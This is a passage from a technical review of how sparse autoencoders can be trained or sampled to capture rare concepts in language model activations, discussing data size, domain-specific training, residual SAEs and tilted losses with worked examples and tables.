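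| Method | Tokens read | Time on one GPU | Average occurrences | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 3 million | 1 minute | 0.3 | 74% |
| Equal split of medical and other text | 3 million | 1 minute | 15 | Under 0.0001% |
| Larger uniform sample | 150 million | 50 minutes | 15 | Under 0.0001% |
| All the medical text | 10 million | 3 minutes | 100 | None |
| Full pass | 1 billion | 5.6 hours | 100 | None |

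For this concept, reading all the medical text works as well as a full pass and takes a hundredth of the time, but the researchers have to guess correctly that the concept is medical. A full pass works equally well for concepts in any kind of text and requires no guess, which makes it worth the 5.6 hours on one GPU. With a much larger model or dataset, a sample that is half uniform and half stratified is probably the best choice.

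A direct comparison would take fairly little compute, because after one full pass with every firing saved, researchers could simulate thousands of uniform and stratified samples from the 600 gigabytes of records without running the model again. They could then check how many features each kind of sample missed, and how often its examples led to a different description from the one based on all the text.

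## Can SAEs be trained to learn more rare concepts?

If an SAE has no thulium feature, researchers have to change its training to get one. They can use more text, choose more varied activations, take the text from one subject, or change the loss. The case for using text from one subject is the strongest, although nobody seems to have measured how much rarer a concept can be and still get a feature with this method.

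### More text

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how much text an SAE needs. They ran web pages through three language models and trained SAEs on a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations, or on all of them (5, 25, 50 or 500 million activations), then compared the smaller runs with the largest.

The amount of training data made little difference to how well the SAEs reconstructed activations. A standard way to test reconstruction is to put the rebuilt activations back into the language model and measure how well it still predicts text. The score is 1 if the model predicts as well as it did with the original activations, and 0 if it does as badly as when they are replaced with zeros. BatchTopK SAEs trained on 500 million activations from Gemma 2 2B scored on average only 0.007 higher than those trained on 5 million, and 0.002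 higher than those trained on 50 million.

The features themselves differed much more. Ghosh and colleagues paired each feature with one in the 500-million SAE, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a match only if both pairings picked the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7:

| Model and SAE design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
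| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them when only the random seed changed. The models and criteria differ, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the 29% match at 50 million, but much of the mismatch there could be due to chance instead of a lack of text.

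The two SAEs may have started from the same random weights. If they did, some features may match partly because they began in the same place, which could also have pushed the figures up. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same number in both SAEs (2782, for example). With thousands of features in each SAE, this would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights were different.

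Ghosh and colleagues also leave it unclear how long the smaller runs lasted. They write that they used each activation once and kept the number of training steps the same for every budget. Both can't be true with batches of 2,048, because 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the smaller runs took fewer steps, some features may have failed to match because training stopped early.

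These results don't separate rare features from common ones, but we can estimate how often a rare concept would appear in training. If "thulium" occurs once in 100 million tokens, it would appear 0.05 times on average in a random sample of 5 million tokens and five times in 500 million. The reconstruction score would hardly change if the SAE missed it entirely, so a good score after 5 million tokens is no reason to stop training when the goal is to find rare concepts.

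More text helps only if the SAE has enough features to use it. These SAEs had 16,384 or 65,536 features. If the threshold that Templeton and colleagues found applies here, a concept needs to occur about once in 16,384 tokens for the smaller SAEs to have an even chance of learning a feature for it. Such a concept occurs about 300 times in the smallest training set (5 million tokens) and 30,000 times in the largest (500 million), so the number of features probably limits which concepts these SAEs learn. With 10 million features, the threshold would be about once in 10 million tokens. A concept that rare would occur only 0.5 times on average in the smallest training set and 50 times in the largest, so the amount of text would matter a great deal.

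Longer training may also worsen feature absorption. In the ReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, measured absorption was about ten percentage points higher after training on 500 million activations than after 5 million. Absorption requires specific features, so it might have increased partly because the SAEs had learned more of them.

### Choosing unusual activations

A random 1% of the activations contains common and rare concepts in their usual proportions. Ghosh and colleagues also tried farthest-point selection, which starts with one activation and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already picked, so it avoids near-duplicates.

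SAEs trained on this selection scored higher in automated interpretation than SAEs trained on a random selection in 79% of comparisons. The gains were small. On Gemma 2 2B, they averaged about 0.01 for ReLU SAEs and 0.03 for BatchTopK SAEs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reconstruction got worse at every budget, by 0.02 at 5 million activations and by less than 0.01 at 50 million.

Part of the gain could come from sparsity. At 5 million activations, one BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B had 63 active features per token with farthest-point selection and 86 with random selection. Sparser SAEs often score higher anyway. In one set of ReLU SAEs in the same paper, the score rose from 0.82 to 0.87 as the number of active features fell from about 500 to 100.

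Farthest-point selection can miss rare concepts, even though it treats the thousandth passage about football as redundant, because the distance between activations depends heavily on their length. Two activations of length 100 at right angles to each other are about 141 apart. Increasing the length of one to 130 raises the distance to 164, while keeping its original length and adding a rare concept of strength 10 in a new direction raises it only to 142. The method will therefore choose the long activation over the one with the rare concept.

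This matches what Ghosh and colleagues observed. At 5 million activations, farthest-point selection chose activations that were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream for Gemma 2 2B, and 34% longer for Qwen3-8B. Long activations may come from odd formatting or unusual positions in the text as easily as from rare concepts.

Avoiding near-duplicates can also make a rare concept harder to learn. An SAE learns a concept from repeated examples, but once the method has picked one token about thulium, it is less likely to pick similar ones. Ghosh and colleagues apply the selection separately to each new batch of text, so it could still pick thulium again in a later batch. At best, it would keep the five mentions that the 500-million-token stream contains, while a random 1% sample would keep 0.05 on average.

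Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, an SAE trained on a random share of the activations learns the same features as one trained on all of them. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that only one set of features minimizes the loss. It doesn't cover farthest-point selection, which changes the average loss that training minimizes. Researchers can't correct for this change by weighting the activations, as they can in an analysis sample, because the weights would cancel the extra emphasis on rare activations.

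### Text from one subject

If an SAE has too few features to cover every concept, researchers can train it on text where the concepts they care about are common. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, do this without collecting millions of tokens by hand. They start with a small seed of text on a subject, search a large corpus for similar passages, and continue training a general SAE on what they find. They call the result a specialised SAE.

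For physics, the seed was 9,200 tokens from research papers. Muhamed and colleagues used it to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on them. The SAE was for an early Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They compared several ways to search:

| Method | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| BM25 | Words in common with the seed, with more weight on words that few documents contain |
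| Dense retrieval | Similar meaning, judged by a model that turns each passage into a vector |
| TracIn | Passages that would change the SAE in the same direction as the seed |

TracIn uses the gradient of the SAE's loss, which gives the direction in which a training step would move the weights. The score for a passage $z$ and a seed $z'$ is

$$\nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z')$$

A positive score means that a small training step on the passage would also lower the loss on the seed. Scoring a whole corpus this way takes a lot of computing power, so Muhamed and colleagues first cut the corpus to 1% with one of the other methods and then used TracIn to rank what was left.

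They judged each SAE by how well the language model predicted physics text when the SAE's reconstructed activations replaced the original ones. TracIn did best, followed by dense retrieval, which was slightly worse, then BM25, and finally further training on all of OpenWebText. The order was similar for toxic text, where the seed was only 4,072 tokens. Dense retrieval alone seems good enough for most purposes.

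BM25 did particularly badly on a second physics test, which used questions and instructions instead of papers. Training repeatedly on the seed similarly improved results on papers but worsened them on the second test. In both cases, the SAE had probably learned too much about how physicists write papers and too little about physics.

Retrieval can make a concept appear much more often. Suppose a concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens of physics text and once in 10 million tokens of general text. It would occur about 140 times in 13.9 million tokens of physics text, but only once or twice in the same amount of general text. A feature for it would also reduce the average loss 100 times as much on the physics text, so the SAE could learn it instead of concepts that are common elsewhere.

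But Muhamed and colleagues warn that searching with an unrepresentative seed can produce an SAE that misses relevant concepts. They propose using specialised SAEs to detect deception, among other things. An auditor could collect examples of deception to use as a seed, but couldn't do this for an unknown trigger phrase.

### Are rare tokens a good stand-in for rare concepts?

Common tokens also dominate the average prediction score on physics text, so a better score doesn't show that the specialised SAE learned rare concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore checked which tokens each feature promotes. They used a technique called the logit lens, which multiplies each feature's direction by the matrix that the language model uses to score possible next tokens, and took the ten highest-scoring tokens for each feature. They counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared in at least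 one feature's top ten.

The specialised SAE covered noticeably more of the rare tokens than an SAE trained further on OpenWebText. Many of these tokens were physics terms. This is encouraging, but rare tokens may be a poor substitute for rare concepts.

A feature that promotes a token doesn't necessarily represent the matching concept. A feature for lasers might have "thulium" among the ten tokens it promotes most, because the word is a plausible continuation of a sentence about lasers. The SAE would then be counted as having learned thulium even though it has no feature for it.

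Every feature also has a top ten tokens, whether or not the feature means anything, so 16,384 features have 163,840 top-ten places in total. Most tokens in a language model's vocabulary are rare, so even random directions would cover many rare tokens. Comparing the SAE with another SAE helps control for this, but comparing it with random directions would control for it better.

The test can also miss real concepts. The model may split a rare word into several common pieces, leaving no single token for it. Many concepts that matter to auditors, such as code with a hidden backdoor, have no token either. A better test would take a list of physics concepts with known frequencies and check on new passages whether each SAE has a feature that fires on each concept.

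### Professors, nurses and gender

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether a specialised SAE is more useful. They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses' biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They then tested it on a balanced set of biographies of male and female professors and nurses. Its accuracy on the worst of these four groups was 24.4%.

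They then switched off SAE features that the classifier relied on for gender. The specialised SAEs had received further training on 8 million tokens from the Pile, retrieved with just five biographies as the seed. The table gives accuracy for the worst group, before and after they retrained the classifier on the original one-sided data:

| SAE | After switching off features | After retraining as well |
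|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 features | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, 32,768 features | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, from the cut version | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Retraining the classifier shrinks the full-size specialised SAE's lead from 12.5 percentage points to half a point. For the small SAEs, the lead is still about 31 points after retraining.

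That last result shows that further training can repair an SAE with missing features, but the features were missing because Muhamed and colleagues had kept only the first 4,096. Training on almost any text might therefore have helped. Their abstract describes the 12.5-point gain as an improvement over the pretrained general SAE. A fairer comparison would be with a general SAE trained further on 8 million random tokens.

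The test also provides little evidence about rare concepts, because gender is one of the most common concepts in English text, and nursing and universities are familiar topics. It is better evidence that an SAE can represent familiar concepts more cleanly after training on relevant text.

### Refusals in web pages and in chats

Chatbots often refuse harmful requests, but few web pages contain such requests. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this scarcity affects how an SAE represents refusal.

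Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chatbot, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. One was trained on text from the Pile and the other on real conversations with chatbots. The researchers put the Pile passages into the chatbot's usual message format so that both SAEs would see that format in training.

To locate refusal in the model, they recorded its activations at the last token before its answer for 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average. Earlier research had linked this "refusal direction" to whether a model refuses. They repeated the subtraction on the activations rebuilt by each SAE to see how much of the direction each SAE preserved.

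The chat SAE preserved the direction much better than the Pile SAE did. A single feature from the chat SAE approximated the direction better than 32 features from the Pile SAE combined. Two of the three features that contributed most in the chat SAE fired at the end of harmful requests, and the third fired at the end of harmless ones. One of the top three in the Pile SAE fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

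The Pile SAE's lack of a clear feature for refusal would have been hard to guess from general measures. On chat text, it explained 75% of the variance, only six percentage points less than the chat SAE's 81%. On the Pile, it explained 81% and the chat SAE explained 74%.

Kissane and colleagues think the Pile SAE had a feature for harmful subjects in general, because it fired on words such as "bomb". Their intuition is that this broad feature lowers the loss more than one for harmful requests would, because harmful subjects are common in web text and harmful requests are rare. This fits the allocation argument, but they didn't count how often either occurs.

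They also trained SAEs on the base model, which is Qwen before it was trained as a chatbot. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text preserved the refusal direction better than one trained on the chatbot with the Pile. For this concept, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. Unlike the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment, this one changed the SAE's training text while keeping the model the same, so it separates the effect of the SAE's training data from the effect of the model's own.

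The experiment covers one small model, one SAE design and one SAE per dataset, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Rarity may also not explain all of it. The refusal direction comes from the formatting tokens just before an answer. If chat messages are shorter than Pile documents, as they probably are, these tokens make up a larger share of the chat data, and the chat SAE was trained more on reconstructing them.

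### Medicine, chemistry and Russian

The largest claims for subject-specific SAEs come from medicine. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of similar size and sparsity. O'Neill and colleagues also found clear features for medical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste, while their examples from Gemma Scope included features for "often" and "get".

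The comparison favours the medical SAEs. Of the 195,000 examples, 183,000 came from one collection of entrance-exam questions, and all of them had the same layout. An SAE trained on this text has learned the exam's style as well as the medicine. Training used 49 million of the 50 million tokens, leaving little unseen text from the same source for testing.

O'Neill and colleagues also report that less of the medical SAEs' remaining error was linearly predictable. This suggests that these SAEs missed fewer concepts, if Engels and colleagues are right that concepts an SAE hasn't learned lie mostly in the predictable part. However, the unpredictable part was larger than for Gemma Scope.

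Training on narrow data may cause feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among many overly specific features. O'Neill and colleagues argue that training on one subject reduces splitting, but their evidence is better reconstruction and clearer descriptions, not a count of split features. There is also an argument that narrow data increases splitting. Suppose an SAE has separate features for "child" and "fever". When both concepts occur with a strength of 1 and the sparsity penalty is 0.2, the two features add 0.4 to the loss. A single feature for the combination adds 0.28, so it lowers the loss by 0.12 each time. A feature for a concept that the SAE has missed lowers the loss by 0.8 each time that concept occurs. The combination therefore gets a feature first if it is more than about seven times as common as the missing concept.

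Restricting the text to medicine doesn't change how common this combination is compared with other medical concepts, but it frees the features that would have gone to non-medical concepts. An SAE of the same size then learns rarer medical concepts, and also rarer combinations of them, much as a larger general SAE would. If the subject is very narrow, there may be few concepts left to learn but many combinations. A smaller SAE would limit the splitting and take less computing power to train.

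Another drawback is that an SAE can lose its general features. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a general SAE further on United Nations debates. The share of variance it explained rose to 85% on the debates but fell from 72% to 52% on general text.

Their alternative leaves the general SAE alone and trains a second, small one on its mistakes. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ that the general SAE rebuilds as $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the second SAE learns to predict

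$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

on text from one subject. Adding its output to $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ then gives a better reconstruction. The table gives the variance explained on each subject for an SAE on Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Text | General SAE | With a second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% | 72% |
| Russian | 46% | 73% |
| UN debates | 69% | 77% |

On general text, the figure stayed at about 72% in every case. Adding new features to the general SAE and training only those worked nearly as well. On the debates, the extended SAE explained the same amount of variance but used a few more active features per token.

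The second SAE had only 1,024 features and trained on a billion tokens of each subject. If the threshold of roughly one over the number of features applies, it would learn concepts that occur at least once in about 1,000 tokens of chemistry. Reactions and solvents are that common, but thulium probably isn't. The large gain for Russian also seems to come from common words that an SAE trained mostly on English had missed. A second SAE with more features could presumably learn rarer concepts.

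Researchers can also mix extra text on a subject into the general training data. Kissane and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues, who added text about bioweapons and found that the SAE learned more features on that subject. Classifiers based on those features improved too.

If researchers raise the share of medical text in the training mixture from 1% to 10%, every purely medical concept becomes ten times as common, while other concepts become only about 9% less common. An SAE of the same size might then learn medical concepts ten times rarer and keep most of its other features. But for someone who already has a general SAE, adding a second one takes less work. On the UN debates, Koriagin and colleagues also got a better balance between the debates and general text by adding a second SAE than by further training on several mixtures.

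Training isn't necessary if the general SAE already has the right features but they are hard to find. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) describes a method for picking out the features that belong to a subject and mapping which of them occur together. The method makes an SAE easier to study, but it can't add a missing thulium feature.

### Giving more weight to the worst errors

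Even in physics text, some concepts are rare, and an average loss still favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to tokens that the SAE rebuilds badly. For a batch of $n$ tokens with losses $L_1, \dots, L_n$, it is

$$\tilde L(t) = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

where the tilt $t$ sets how strongly the worst tokens count. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. The influence of token $i$ on a training step is

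$$w_i = \frac{e^{tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{tL_j}}$$

Take a batch of two tokens. One contains iron, for which the SAE has a feature, and has a loss of 0.2. The other contains thulium, for which it has none, and has a loss of 1:

| Tilt | Loss for the batch | Weight of iron | Weight of thulium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.60 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 31% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03% | 99.97% |

A more realistic batch would have 4,095 tokens like the first and one about thulium. The thulium token would then have a weight of 0.02% in the ordinary average and 42% with a tilt of 10.

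Muhamed and colleagues used much larger tilts, 500 and a billion. They first trained an SAE with 64 features on a tiny language model for children's stories. With a tilt of a billion, it rebuilt rare tokens better and more consistently than an ordinary SAE, but its average error was slightly higher. Its features also pointed in more varied directions.

For physics, Muhamed and colleagues used the tilted loss to train the specialised SAE on the retrieved text. Rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens that its features promoted, and this share rose with the tilt. But the comparison scaled the total for each SAE to 1, so the share could have risen either because the SAE covered more rare tokens or because it covered fewer common ones.

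Automated interpretation gave clearer results. Descriptions of the tilted SAE's features were better at predicting where those features fired than descriptions from the ordinary specialised SAE, which were no better than those from the SAE trained further on OpenWebText. Muhamed and colleagues attribute this to the tilted SAE's features being broader and so easier to describe. But breadth can be a drawback for someone looking for thulium, since a broad feature might cover every rare-earth metal. The researchers accept that tilting catches more rare concepts but gives less precise control.

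Some features also fired less often. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that these had specialised in concepts that are rare in the test text. They could equally be artefacts, and the paper's firing counts can't rule this out.

Large tilts also cause practical problems. With a tilt of 500, a loss of 1 gives $e^{500}$, which is too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to store. Subtracting the batch's largest loss from every loss before taking exponentials prevents this overflow, but one token can still determine almost the entire training step. With 1,000 steps, as in the physics experiment, around 1,000 tokens could determine nearly everything the SAE learns. Muhamed and colleagues list slower convergence and numerical instability as limitations. For physics, the language model's usual performance with the tilted SAEs matched its performance with the ordinary specialised SAE only when 85 to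 100 features were active per token. Outside that range, the tilted SAEs had larger errors.

A more moderate tilt, such as 10, would let more tokens contribute to each step, but it would still favour tokens with high losses rather than rarity as such. Garbled text and unusually long activations can also have high losses, so the tilted loss may share the weakness of farthest-point selection.

Tilting also has no effect on a concept that isn't in the batch. If thulium occurs once in 100 million tokens, it appears in about one in every 24,000 batches of 4,096 tokens. In text where it occurs once in 100,000 tokens, such as a collection of papers on lasers, it appears in about one in every 24 batches. The tilted loss is therefore much more likely to help after researchers have found the right text, which is how Muhamed and colleagues used it for physics.
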